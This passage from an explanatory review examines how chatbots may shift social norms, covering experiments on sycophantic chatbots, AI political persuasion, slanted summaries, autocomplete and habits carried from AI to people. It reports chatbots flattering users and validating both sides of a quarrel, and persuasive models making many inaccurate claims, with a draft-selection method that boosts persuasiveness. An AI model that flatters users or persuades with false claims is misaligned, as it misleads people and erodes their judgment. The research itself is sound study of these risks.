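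Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did use a neutral chatbot, with a second AI step that removed any validating language from its replies. In a study of 1,099 people, one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not make them blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than one with a neutral chatbot. This is some evidence that disapproval caused part of the effect in the *Science* experiments, but it is indirect, because blaming someone else is different from feeling in the right or being unwilling to apologise.

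The researchers also followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Compared with users of the neutral chatbot, users of the sycophantic one became slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7) and more inclined to take personal problems to the AI. Both effects were about 0.2 standard deviations. These users spent no less time with other people and showed no loss of intellectual humility.

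Cheng and Lee also co-wrote this work, so it would be valuable for an independent team to repeat the live-chat experiment and add a neutral chatbot.

### Why agreement can look objective

Some participants in the *Science* experiments described the approving AI as fair or objective, and one praised its "helpful guidance free from bias". In the live chat, 7% of those who received approval mentioned objectivity in their written comments, compared with 8% of those who received disapproval. So users saw the AI as about equally objective whether it approved or disapproved.

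Cheng and colleagues suggest that people expect machines to be neutral. The bias is also hard to notice because the chatbot has only the user's account. That account probably makes the user's conduct sound sensible, so a favourable reply seems to follow from the facts. With a friend, the user at least knows that loyalty might affect the answer.

In the second experiment, approval had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser was more objective. But the researchers did not assign that belief at random, and people who already thought they were right may have seen an adviser who agreed with them as more objective.

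#### Human labels, AI labels and warnings

Participants in the same experiment read identical replies, but some were told that a person had written them and others that an AI had. Participants trusted the supposed human more, rated the advice as better and were more willing to seek it again. But the label did not significantly change how right they felt they were, how willing they were to repair the relationship, or how much approval affected either.

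A more explicit warning also had little effect. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people talked to a sycophantic chatbot about a real conflict. Some saw a banner throughout the chat saying that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." The warning made people trust the chatbot slightly less and see it as slightly less objective, but it had no detectable effect on how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends. The results are compatible with a small benefit, but not a large one.

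A label might work better when the question is what other people think, because an AI's approval does not increase the number of people who approve. Neither experiment tested this.

### The commercial incentive to agree

Approval also makes users want to come back. In the live chat, participants who received approval rated the replies as better, trusted the chatbot more and were 0.61 points more willing, on a seven-point scale, to use it for similar questions. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues let 500 people try unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the other participants to say its advice was the most useful. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people discussing their opinions rated an objective chatbot 0.7 to 0.8 points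 lower for respect, on a five-point scale, than flattering or unmodified versions.

A company that designs its chatbot around user satisfaction therefore has a reason to keep it agreeable, even if ratings didn't originally cause the sycophancy. But the incentive is limited, since almost half of those 500 people preferred another style, and a company may gain from a reputation for candour. Anthropic's reduction in sycophancy suggests that commercial pressure alone doesn't determine how a chatbot behaves. The experiments also don't show how many customers a company would lose by making its chatbot franker, because participants only rated or chose chatbots and didn't pay for a subscription.

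### Did anyone ask what other people would think?

None of these studies asked participants what most people would think of their conduct. The live-chat experiments measured how participants judged their own conduct. The warning-label study's question began "In your opinion" and asked whether the participant's behaviour was right or wrong. A user could believe that reading the messages was justified and still expect most friends to disapprove.

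Two other measures came closer to capturing beliefs about other people. After talking to a sycophantic chatbot, people expected to need slightly more effort to make a friend, relative or partner understand them (d = 0.18, compared with the neutral chatbot). In the three-week study, sycophancy made no detectable difference to how participants compared themselves with the average person. Neither measure shows whether participants expected other people's approval.

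A chatbot's approval could still change what users think the norm is, if they treat the chatbot as a typical outsider. But if it tells both sides of a quarrel that they did nothing wrong, its approval is weak evidence of what other people think, just as a refusal is weak evidence from a chatbot that refuses almost everything. It may tell the user who read the messages that suspicion is natural, and tell the partner that anger at the intrusion is too. Both may feel more certain that they are right without learning how most couples regard snooping.

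In one of the experiments by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, people who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot felt more strongly that they had already discussed their problem enough (d = 0.26). Users who feel this way might not tell a friend what they did, and so might miss the friend's disapproval. The psychologist Anat Perry, quoted in the Miami Herald's *AI flattery undermining our ability to handle criticism, study finds*, argues that moral understanding develops through this kind of friction between people.

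The norm most directly at risk may be that people should apologise when they have hurt someone. Partners and friends notice a missing apology, but they may never learn that someone read their phone. If many users stopped apologising, the people around them could come to expect fewer apologies and feel less obliged to offer their own. So far the evidence covers only users apologising less, and it comes only from intentions and messages written for a study.

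## Arguments that change moral and political views

Chatbots can also change people's opinions by arguing with them, and researchers have tested this on tens of thousands of people. In the largest experiments, a conversation of about nine minutes moved political opinions by roughly 9 points on a 100-point scale, and more than a third of the effect remained a month later. These experiments measured participants' own opinions but not their beliefs about other people.

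### How far a conversation moves a political opinion

The largest study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), involved 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants first rated from 0 to 100 how far they agreed with statements of a political opinion. One of 19 language models then argued for one side of the issue, which came from a set of 707, and participants rated the statements again. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

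The average conversation moved opinions 9.4 points towards the model's side, and participants who had initially disagreed with that side moved 15.2 points. Participants could stop after two turns and still be paid, but they continued for seven on average, which suggests they didn't find the conversations tedious. Outside an experiment, people would have to start these conversations themselves, and few people open a chatbot wanting to be talked out of their political views.

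Some participants read a 200-word persuasive message instead, to test whether the conversation itself mattered. A message by GPT-4.5 moved opinions by 6.9 points, and a conversation with it moved them by 3.6 points more, or 52%. With GPT-4o, conversation's advantage was 2.9 points, or 41%. Part of this advantage may come from the fact that a nine-minute conversation can include more facts than a 200-word message.

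When the researchers contacted participants again a month later, 36 to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. If the original effect was 9 points, that leaves between 3 and 4 points. Some participants may have changed their answers to please the researchers, but that seems unlikely to explain an effect that lasts a month.

#### What made the models more persuasive

| Change to the model | Extra persuasion (points) |
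|---|---|
| A newer version of GPT-4o (March 2025) instead of an older one (August 2024) | 3.50 |
| Choosing the most promising of several draft replies, in open models | 2.32 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Choosing among draft replies, in commercial models | 0.63 |
| Tailoring the argument to the user | 0.43 |

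Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model on earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the second model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. With this method, a small model that anyone can download was at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. A campaign group could therefore build a persuasive chatbot without a large company's permission or budget.

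Tailoring arguments to each participant did surprisingly little, given how much people worry about it. The researchers gave models each participant's initial opinion and reasons, and in some versions their age, gender and politics, but no method added more than a point.

The researchers also compared eight instructions about how to persuade. Models told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.34 points, and models told to provide information moved them by 10.60. The next-best instruction beat the simple one by 1.37 points, so the instruction to appeal to social norms, which was one of the others, did at least 0.9 points worse than the instruction to provide information. Moral reframing and deep canvassing, two methods that human campaigners favour, did worse than the simple instruction. Moral reframing presents a position in terms of the listener's own values. In deep canvassing,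 the persuader listens without judging and exchanges personal stories.

Hackenburg and colleagues didn't measure beliefs about others, which appeals to norms should affect most directly. We therefore can't conclude from their study that such appeals have little effect on norms.

#### The cost in accuracy

People seem to be persuaded by factual claims. Across the eight instructions, each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate, but when the newer GPT-4o was instructed to use information, 62% were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. With the same instruction, GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

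The researchers estimate that a chatbot combining the most effective methods would move opinions by 15.9 points on average. It would make 22.5 checkable claims per conversation, and about 30% of them would be inaccurate.

The false claims don't appear to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The false claims probably appear because a model that makes dozens of claims runs out of accurate ones. The danger for norms is that a model looking for supporting facts may also invent a statistic to back a checkable claim such as "most people your age agree."

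Conversations can also change what voters think of candidates. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025, *Nature*) reports experiments in which people talked to a model that favoured one of the two leading candidates in an American, Canadian or Polish election. In the United States, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved about 10 points. The effect was probably smaller in the United States because voters there had already heard most of the arguments about Trump.

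### Influence that nobody intended

In all these experiments, researchers told the models to persuade, but people more often ask chatbots for information. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (2026), Shu, Karell and colleagues tested whether the way a chatbot presents accurate information also changes opinions.

The researchers asked GPT-4o to summarise the Seattle General Strike of 1919, when 65,000 workers stopped work, and the 1968 student protests that led to the first departments of ethnic studies. The 1,912 participants read GPT-4o's ordinary summaries, summaries it had written with a liberal or conservative slant, or Wikipedia's. They then gave their views on related questions, such as whether strikes are appropriate, which the researchers scored from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

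| Summary | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – |
| GPT-4o, ordinary | 3.57 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal slant | 3.67 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative slant | 3.36 | −0.13 |

The ordinary summaries had about half the effect of the deliberately liberal ones. But this result is fragile, because when the researchers analysed liberals, moderates and conservatives separately, the ordinary summaries had no significant effect on any group, and a further analysis found moderate evidence of no effect in each. The experiment also compares only two texts, so it can't show whether GPT-4o leans left of a neutral account or Wikipedia leans right of one. In supplementary tests, GPT-4o tended to give a liberal slant to a wide range of similar events.

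Daniel Karell, the study's senior author, says in Yale University's *AI’s hidden bias* (2026) that the effects are modest but could compound for someone who often asks chatbots for facts. Whether they compound depends on how long each effect lasts, which the experiment didn't measure because participants gave their opinions right after reading.

#### Suggestions while writing

AI can also influence people as they write down their own opinions. Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, describes an experiment by Maurice Jakesch in which more than 1,500 people wrote a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Some had an AI writing assistant whose suggestions favoured one side. They were twice as likely as people writing without AI to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant, and more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion.

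Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and others at Cornell University have since tested more topics, including standardised testing, the death penalty and whether felons should vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* reports that slanted suggestions moved attitudes by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, more than a static list of arguments did.

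Scientific American reports that attitudes changed even among people who used none of the suggested text, though a writer still has to read a suggestion to reject it. Some people may accept a convenient sentence and then feel bound to agree with what they have "written", but that can't explain the whole effect.

Participants' attitudes still shifted when the researchers warned them, either before or after they wrote, that the AI was biased. A warning banner on a flattering chatbot similarly had little effect on how right its users thought they were. Perhaps people don't know what to do with such a warning, because someone who has just read three arguments against the death penalty can't easily work out what they would have thought without them.

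Autocomplete may also change what users think is normal to say. They could take a suggested sentence as a sign of what people usually write about the subject, much as search suggestions seem to show what everyone else is looking for. The reported results, however, concern participants' own attitudes.

### Influence that people welcome and influence they don't

The same methods can reduce or strengthen prejudice. In *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?*, Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues (2026) tried to increase support for transgender rights. In November 2024 they randomly assigned 2,877 Americans to a short conversation with GPT-4o or to no conversation. Participants had first answered a questionnaire about their moral values, which GPT-4o used to choose its arguments. For example, it might stress equal treatment to someone who valued fairness, and the views of medical organisations to someone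 who valued authority.

| Measure | Immediate effect | Effect one week later |
|---|---|---|
| Support for transgender rights (index) | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Warmth towards transgender people (0–100) | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| Willingness to act (index) | 0.23 | 0.04 |

These are the researchers' most heavily adjusted estimates. All three immediate effects were statistically significant, but none of the later ones were. Crabtree and colleagues conclude that the gains faded. The gains in warmth and willingness to act clearly did, but the estimate for support hardly changed. It lost significance because more than half the participants didn't come back, which made every estimate less precise.

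During the first session, 12.2% of the people assigned to the conversation also left, compared with 1.5% of the others. If those who left disliked the chatbot's message, the people who stayed would look more persuaded than the whole group was. The researchers adjusted for the differences they had measured, but they couldn't adjust for irritation that the survey didn't record. The experiment also doesn't show that matching arguments to people's values helped, because every conversation used matching. Hackenburg and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt that it did.

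Williams-Ceci, Minkowitz and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphic AI Chatbots Increase Belief In a Sexist Stereotype Among Conservative Women*, report two experiments with 2,065 people in total. Human-like chatbots strengthened belief in a sexist stereotype among conservative women, apparently because these participants saw the chatbots as more human and more trustworthy. This suggests that a chatbot's manner can matter as well as its arguments, but an effect in one subgroup needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it heavily.

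People may also resent a chatbot that changes their mind with good arguments. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026), 83 people discussed whether economic growth helps environmental protection. One chatbot always disagreed with them, another always agreed, and a third gave arguments on both sides. After talking to the chatbot that disagreed, 59% changed their stated position, compared with 31% after the balanced one. Participants trusted the disagreeing chatbot less, but often praised its reasoning.

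Even among people who talked to the chatbot that always agreed with them, 33% changed their position. Some may have talked themselves out of it, and others may not have had a firm opinion in the first place. Some answers will change between two surveys even when nobody argues against them, so a persuasion study has to separate those changes from the chatbot's effect.

### A closer look at the moral judgments of 53 students

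In the study *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, 53 people recruited at the University of Hong Kong rated eight scenarios from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). In one, a manager promotes a relative who is bad at the job. In another, a man loudly tells his wife that the dinner she cooked tastes awful.

After rating each scenario, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the scenario again. For four scenarios, the chatbot discussed the case and tried to change the rating. For the other four, the controls, it chatted about something harmless, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. Forty-seven people rated all eight scenarios a third time about two weeks later.

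The chatbot argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. If the rating was exactly 5, the chatbot picked a direction at random.

| Ratings | First | After the chat | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Control scenarios (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

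Ratings moved in the direction the chatbot argued for and stayed there. But the chatbot almost always argued for a rating closer to the middle of the scale, and ratings would have moved that way by chance anyway.

#### Regression to the mean

Any rating reflects both a person's settled view and chance variation in the moment. Suppose 90 students all think, on reflection, that promoting a relative deserves a 5, but on any given day a third of them answer 4, a third 5 and a third 6. If the researchers ask again later, the 30 who first said 4 and the 30 who first said 6 will both average 5, a rise of one point for the first group and a fall of one point for the second. A chatbot that followed the rule above would seem to have persuaded both groups, even if what it said had nothing to do with the question.

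Statisticians call this regression to the mean. People really do differ in their views, so extreme ratings usually move only part of the way back:

expected second rating = average + r × (first rating − average)

Here r is the correlation between first and second ratings. If r were 1, chance would cause no shift. If the average were 6 and r were 0.8, people who first answered 7.5 would average 7.2 the second time, and people who first answered 3.2 would average about 3.8. In this example, chance would account for 0.3 of the 0.5-point shift toward leniency and a bit under half of the 1.25-point shift toward strictness. The true share is probably smaller when the ratings are five minutes apart, because people remember the answer they have just given, but after two weeks they forget it.

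#### The researchers' reply

The researchers anticipated this objection and split the control scenarios into those participants had first rated above 5 and below 5, since regression to the mean should affect these too. Right after the chat, ratings had changed significantly for the scenarios the chatbot had argued about, but not for either control set. The difference was significant for both leniency (p = 0.045) and strictness (p = 0.008). So the conversations probably did change people's judgments at the time, although the evidence for leniency only just passes the usual threshold.

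The reply works less well for the later ratings. By then, ratings of the control scenarios that had started above 5 had fallen (p = 0.005), which the researchers attribute to regression. Ratings of the scenarios the chatbot had argued about stayed roughly the same after the conversation, which the researchers interpret as lasting persuasion. But if one set of ratings holds steady while the other falls towards it, the gap between them shrinks. The researchers tested the two periods separately, but the relevant test would compare the whole change, from first rating to last, in discussed and control scenarios that started equally high.

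The overall measure of persuasion doesn't solve the problem. For the discussed scenarios, it counts any movement in the chatbot's direction as a success, so regression to the mean raises the score. For the control scenarios, it counts rises as positive and falls as negative, so regression from the two ends of the scale tends to cancel out.

The study could have avoided this problem by having the chatbot argue for leniency or strictness at random, regardless of the first rating. Half the people who gave high first ratings would then have heard arguments for going even higher. Regression to the mean would have lowered both halves' ratings equally, so any difference between them would have come from the arguments.

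#### Why the reported effects differ so much

The paper reports very large effects for each direction, with a Cohen's d of up to 1.58 right after the chat and more than 2 after two weeks, but the overall effect is only 0.18 at first and 0.41 later. Some difference is reasonable because the overall measure subtracts the change in the control scenarios and the directional figures don't. However, most of the gap looks like an arithmetic error.

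Here, d is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes, but the published d values look like the standard deviations themselves. For instance, when the chatbot argued for strictness, ratings rose by 1.25 points, and the published d was 1.58. If 1.58 is actually the standard deviation, d is 1.25 divided by 1.58, or 0.79. With 26 people, a d of 0.79 gives a p-value of about 0.001 after the study's correction for multiple tests, matching the published value. A d of 1.58 would have given a far smaller p-value.

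| Effect | After the chat: published d | Recalculated | Two weeks later: published d | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards strictness | 1.58 | 0.79 | 2.27 | 0.65 |
| Towards leniency | 0.83 | 0.61 | 1.05 | 0.64 |
| Overall, against control | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.31 |

After recalculation, most of the gap disappears, and the effects no longer appear to have grown stronger over two weeks. Average ratings moved slightly further, but people's changes also varied more, so the overall effect fell from about half a standard deviation to about a third. The later figure still includes an unknown amount of regression to the mean.

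The researchers also conclude that participants didn't notice the manipulation, because participants found the persuasive chatbot no more convincing and no less likeable than the one that talked about pets. Asking participants directly whether the chatbot had tried to change their minds would have been a simpler test. Judgments of how much punishment people deserved changed less consistently than judgments of immorality, and two weeks later the overall effect on punishment was no longer detectable.

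### From a changed opinion to a changed norm

Suppose a chatbot convinces a user that reading a partner's messages is acceptable when there is good reason for suspicion. The user's personal attitude has changed, but the perceived norm may or may not change, depending on what the user concludes about other people's views.

A user persuaded that snooping is fine may assume that others agree, because people often treat their own view as evidence of what is normal. The argument may also have included information about what others do. And the user may mention the new view to friends, who then know of at least one person who holds it.

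A user who knows that a chatbot changed their mind has a reason to think that other people, who never had that conversation, still disapprove of their new view. If the chatbot said that most people overlook its argument, the user may feel more unusual than before. They are then likely to keep quiet, as did the Syracuse fraternity members who privately favoured admitting minorities.

Enough private conversions of this sort would produce a new case of pluralistic ignorance. Suppose 40 of every 100 adults in a town accept snooping, and everyone knows it. A chatbot then persuades another 20, so that 60 accept it. If nobody mentions the subject, people will still believe the figure is 40, and the norm against snooping will survive even though most adults now accept snooping. A persuasion experiment in the town would report a 20-point rise in acceptance despite the unchanged norm.

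The transgender-rights experiment's index of willingness to act covered signing a petition, posting on social media and discussing the subject with friends or family, all of which other people can see. This was the measure that rose clearly after the conversation, but the increase had almost disappeared a week later. If that pattern is typical, newly persuaded people might tell others in the first few days, but after that most of them say no more about it than they would have anyway.

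Researchers could learn much more by adding one question to the surveys they already run: "Out of 100 adults in this country, how many do you think agree with this statement?" They would put it to the people who talked to the chatbot and to the control group, and compare the average guesses. Together with the usual question about the participant's own view, there are four main possible results:

| | Guess about others stays the same | Guess about others changes |
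|---|---|---|
| **Own opinion changes** | Private persuasion, with the perceived norm intact | Both have changed, so the norm itself may be at risk |
| **Own opinion stays the same** | No detectable effect | The perceived norm has changed without any persuasion |

Existing studies can't distinguish the two results in the top row, and they would record both results in the bottom row as failures. Yet a chatbot that changed nobody's opinion but convinced people that their neighbours had changed theirs could affect a norm more than one that persuaded everyone to change their own. The extra question would also allow a fairer test of the instruction to appeal to social norms, since a model given that instruction might change personal opinions less than one told to use facts, but change beliefs about other people more.

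## Habits carried from AI to other people

A chatbot can also affect how people treat each other without arguing for anything or mentioning what others do. Users can give it orders, ignore half its answer and leave without thanking it, and it never takes offence. If they get used to this, they might start treating people the same way. Researchers call it spillover when a habit or judgment formed in one setting carries over into another. Several experiments have found spillover from AI to people, but mostly within minutes of the interaction, and none has shown that a norm changed.

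### Manners towards machines

For about thirty years, researchers mainly studied how people carry their social habits over to computers. According to the 1994 "computers are social actors" theory, people bring manners such as politeness and turn-taking to computers, as they do to each other. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans*, suggest that people now also carry habits from AI to other people. In what they call norm leakage, people get used to giving AI curt orders and then talk to humans the same way. They think sycophancy makes this worse, because a chatbot that agrees with everything rewards bluntness and seldom requires users to justify themselves or make amends. Users may then find it odd or frustrating when a person objects.

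People are often curt with AI. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) classified 250,000 conversations by the user's tone. It rated 81.5% as blunt, meaning terse, unsoftened commands, 5.6% as polite, and 0.9% as rude. Šekrst and Karlić (2026), in *How To Do Things With Prompts*, compared 1,000 ChatGPT prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025. Politeness had become rarer, and users more often left the chatbot to work out what they wanted. *No Universal Courtesy* (2026) cites an experiment with 1,684 people in which politeness declined faster during a session with an AI than during one with a person.

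But people have typed fragments into search engines for decades, apparently without talking to shop assistants that way. Gu and colleagues would reply that using a chatbot is much more like human conversation than using a search engine is, and that habits spread more easily between settings that seem similar.

### A caption and an email

*People judge others more harshly after talking to bots* (Tey, Mazar and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with 1,261 people. Each participant and a partner had two and a half minutes to write a funny caption for a photo. The partner was always GPT-4, but half the participants believed it was a person called Alex. Everyone then rated the caption "Im bearly full!", supposedly written by another participant called Taylor.

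People who thought they had worked with an AI gave Taylor lower ratings, with a Cohen's d of 0.24 in the first experiment. The effect was similar in the second experiment, whether Taylor would see the rating (0.24) or not (0.21). With a d of 0.24, a random member of the AI group would give a lower rating than a random member of the other group about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference between the groups.

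Participants had been more demanding towards the AI and had treated it more as a tool. But they had not been detectably less polite to it, so a drop in politeness is unlikely to explain the harsher ratings. Impatience for results may have carried over instead. Participants also got more captions from the AI than from "Alex", and seeing more jokes may have made Taylor's seem weaker. The AI group is unlikely to have seen better captions, because a separate group of 946 people found the two groups' captions equally funny.

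In *How Human is AI?*, Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges (2026) told people who supervised others at work to respond to ChatGPT's drafts with praise, blame, anger or a neutral tone. Each participant then wrote an email to Jamie, an imaginary subordinate who had forgotten a testing step before a product launch. To catch anyone who had a chatbot write the email, the researchers hid an instruction in white text to use the word "oblivious" and threw out the 19 emails that contained it.

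In the remaining 151 emails, people who had blamed ChatGPT were more hostile to Jamie than people who had praised it (average ratings of 2.08 and 1.21). The study reports no significant difference between either group and the neutral one, so it is unclear whether blaming an AI makes people harsher or praising it makes them kinder. The people who blamed ChatGPT had also been told to do so, and some may have treated the email as part of the same exercise.

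### Cooperation and punishment

*Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* (Harrell and Traeger, 2025) reports two experiments with 4,171 people. Participants played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with a simple program, then ten rounds with a real person. The researchers told some participants that the program was a bot and others that it was a person. The program always cooperated, always defected, chose at random, or played tit for tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move.

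Those who thought their first partner was a bot cooperated less with their second partner, however the bot had behaved. In the second experiment, their odds of cooperating were 0.74 times those of the other participants. Someone who would otherwise cooperate in 60% of rounds would do so in about 53%. The first experiment found a bigger drop, but participants who had played a bot were also more likely to suspect that their next partner was one. In the second experiment, the two groups were about equally suspicious.

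The first partner's behaviour also affected how participants treated the next person, about as strongly when that partner was a bot as when it was a person. Compared with participants whose first partner had chosen at random, those whose partner had always defected gradually became less cooperative, while those whose partner had played tit for tat or always cooperated started out more cooperative. Participants exploited the bots that always cooperated but went on to treat the next person comparatively well, which fits poorly with the worry that accommodating AI makes people treat each other worse. However, these bots only chose between two moves, and a chatbot that flatters its users may have a different effect.

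Norms also depend on people's willingness to punish those who break them. In *AI-induced indifference* (Zhang, Kyung and colleagues, 2024), an AI or a person gave participants an unfair share of money or tasks. In a second game, participants could give up some of their own reward to punish a different person who had been unfair.

| Experiment | Participants | Chose to punish after an unfair AI | Chose to punish after an unfair person |
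|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair split of money | 499 | 12% | 19% |
| Repeat, a year before ChatGPT's release | 401 | 78% | 88% |
| Repeat, a year after ChatGPT's release | 521 | 74% | 84% |
| Unfair allocation of time, then a game about money | 1,004 | 64% | 77% |

The rates are much higher in the experiments after the first, probably because punishing the unfair player in those also rewarded a fair one. The gap between AI and person was about the same before and after ChatGPT's release, so it doesn't seem to depend on how familiar people are with chatbots. Participants blamed the AI less than they blamed a person, and Zhang and colleagues think this left them less eager to punish injustice afterwards.

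In the caption, cooperation and punishment experiments, the comparison group believed they had dealt with a person. None of the experiments had a group with no first partner. Chatting with Alex may have put people in a generous mood, and an unfair person may have made them angry enough to punish, in which case the AI had no effect. A person is the right comparison when a chatbot replaces a colleague, and the lost goodwill is then real. But if the chatbot replaces a search engine, the experiments may suggest harm where there is none.

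### When machines seem human

Kim and McGill (2024) propose a different kind of spillover in *AI-induced dehumanization*. If a machine seems to have feelings, people may mentally group it with humans and then see humans as slightly more like machines.

In one of five studies, 280 people read an article that described AI as either emotionally gifted or emotionally limited. They then rated an average person on a scale from 0 (an object with no intelligence) to 100 (a fully developed human). The average rating was 78 among those who had read about gifted AI and 83 among those who had read about limited AI. Next, everyone read about harsh working conditions at Amazon and chose a gift card to receive if they won a draw. In the gifted-AI group, 65% chose Amazon's card, compared with 52% in the limited-AI group. In another study, 37% of people who had read about an emotionally sensitive virtual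 assistant gave a 25-cent bonus to a mental health fund for customer service staff, compared with 50% of those who had read about a less sensitive one.

Participants in these studies only read about machines or watched videos of them, so the results may not apply to people who use a chatbot every day. The effect also reversed when the machine was plainly unlike a person. People who watched a robot dance rated humans as less human than did people who watched it do an obstacle course. But if they had also read that the robot had X-ray vision, they rated humans as more human.

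In the experiment on declining politeness that *No Universal Courtesy* cites, a human-like avatar slowed the decline. This creates a problem for designers, because a feature that helps keep users polite to a machine might also lower their view of people.

### Do the effects last?

Few studies have followed people for longer than a single session. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), some people talked to a companion chatbot every day for 21 days while others played word games. The study found no overall difference in loneliness, social health or relationships with family and friends. People who saw the chatbot as more human-like reported more effect on their relationships, but they also tended to want more social contact, which may explain both how they saw the chatbot and the effect they reported. The study wasn't designed to measure courtesy, so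 it could have missed a small decline.

People, including children, are also good at adjusting how they speak to suit the listener. In *Can Conversational Agents Change the Way Children Talk to People?* (Hiniker, Wang and colleagues, 2021), a voice assistant taught 22 children aged five to ten to say "bungo" whenever it talked too slowly. When other speakers later slowed down too, nobody reminded the children of the word. With a second assistant, 77% used it, and 68% used it with a parent, often as a joke. Only 18% used it with a researcher they had just met. Hiniker said that with the researcher, the children "took the socially safe route" (University of Washington, 2021).

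The study suggests that children can learn a way of talking from a machine and still judge who will welcome it, though it was small and involved a made-up word, which is very different from a habit of giving orders. Adults also pick up language from AI. *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova, 2024) reports two randomised experiments in which exposure to AI changed the language human teammates shared and how close-knit the team was.

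Gu and colleagues accept that nobody knows how long these effects last or how large they are outside the laboratory. They also point out that messaging apps already encourage short messages, so AI may not be the cause if people's messages are getting shorter.

### Should chatbots set polite limits?

Gu and colleagues propose that chatbots should help users keep up good habits. A chatbot would:

- stay neutral, without acting like a servant, when a user gives blunt orders;
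- respond to demeaning messages calmly but firmly, instead of complying in silence;
- point out when a request crosses a line of civility;
- be respectful without flattering the user;
- make clear that it is a machine, especially when handing the user over to a human.

They say the proposal still needs careful experiments because it could have unintended effects. Researchers have tested only parts of it, mostly with voice assistants. *No Universal Courtesy* cites a study in which gracious corrections made users more polite, although users who felt morally judged could resist. *Polite But Boring?* (2026) cites another in which users became less polite when they had to begin commands with a word such as "Please" instead of "Hey". Amazon's Echo Dot Kids takes a gentler approach by thanking children for asking nicely, according to GeekWire.

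In *Can chatbots teach us how to behave?*, Lima and Morisseau (2025) argue against assistants that scold abusive users. For example, Amazon Italia and the charity ActionAid released a feature in 2024 that makes Alexa respond to sexist insults by explaining the harm they do. Lima and Morisseau think people may resent the lecture and insult the assistant more. They also see little evidence that people who insult a machine go on to treat others worse. In one study they cite, people who were abusive towards robots were also more abusive on Twitter in general, which the researchers attributed to personality.

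If only 0.9% of conversations are rude, a chatbot that objects to rudeness will do nothing about the much more common habit of giving blunt orders, but one that objects to bluntness will interrupt about four conversations in five.

People may not mind a machine setting limits. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* found that participants considered rejecting an offer no less appropriate for a machine than for a human. But the wording could matter. "Please don't speak to me like that" implies that the chatbot has feelings, which might make real people seem less human if Kim and McGill are right. "A colleague might find that rude" avoids this and tells the user what other people disapprove of.

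A proper test would randomly assign people an ordinary chatbot or one that sets limits, and have them use it for a month or more. Colleagues who didn't know which version each person had would then rate the messages that person sent them. Without such a test, there is little reason to build the limits into products that millions of people use.

### When a habit becomes a norm

If an office worker gets used to giving a chatbot orders, they may start sending colleagues messages like "Numbers by 3." If the colleagues reply coldly or ask what they have done wrong, the worker learns that the old norm still holds and will probably add a greeting next time. The norm changes only when recipients come to expect such messages and stop minding them. In Bicchieri's terms, their empirical expectation changes first, when they notice that many people write this way. Their normative expectation changes when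 they stop believing that their colleagues think people should write more politely. Both changes must also reach people who never use a chatbot, and none of the experiments measured either change.

Harrell and Traeger's results suggest that a habit lasts longer among people who share it. In their first experiment, they paired people whose earlier partners had behaved alike, and the extra cooperation learned from a tit-for-tat partner lasted through the second game. In the second experiment, they paired people at random, and the extra cooperation disappeared by about the halfway point. The two experiments also differed in other ways, but this explanation is plausible.

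Habits can also spread to people who overhear them. Lima and Morisseau suggest that insulting an assistant in private is unlikely to reinforce a norm, but that other people in the room may take it as normal. A child who hears a parent shout at a voice assistant learns how that parent talks, and perhaps how adults talk in general.

Someone used to getting instant answers from a chatbot might say "Show me your phone" to a partner in the tone they use with the chatbot. The partner can refuse, be hurt or leave, which a chatbot doesn't do. As long as most partners react in these ways, the habit will keep meeting resistance. If many couples began handing over their phones without comment, refusing would start to look suspicious and the norm of privacy would weaken.

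## How small effects add up, cancel or spread

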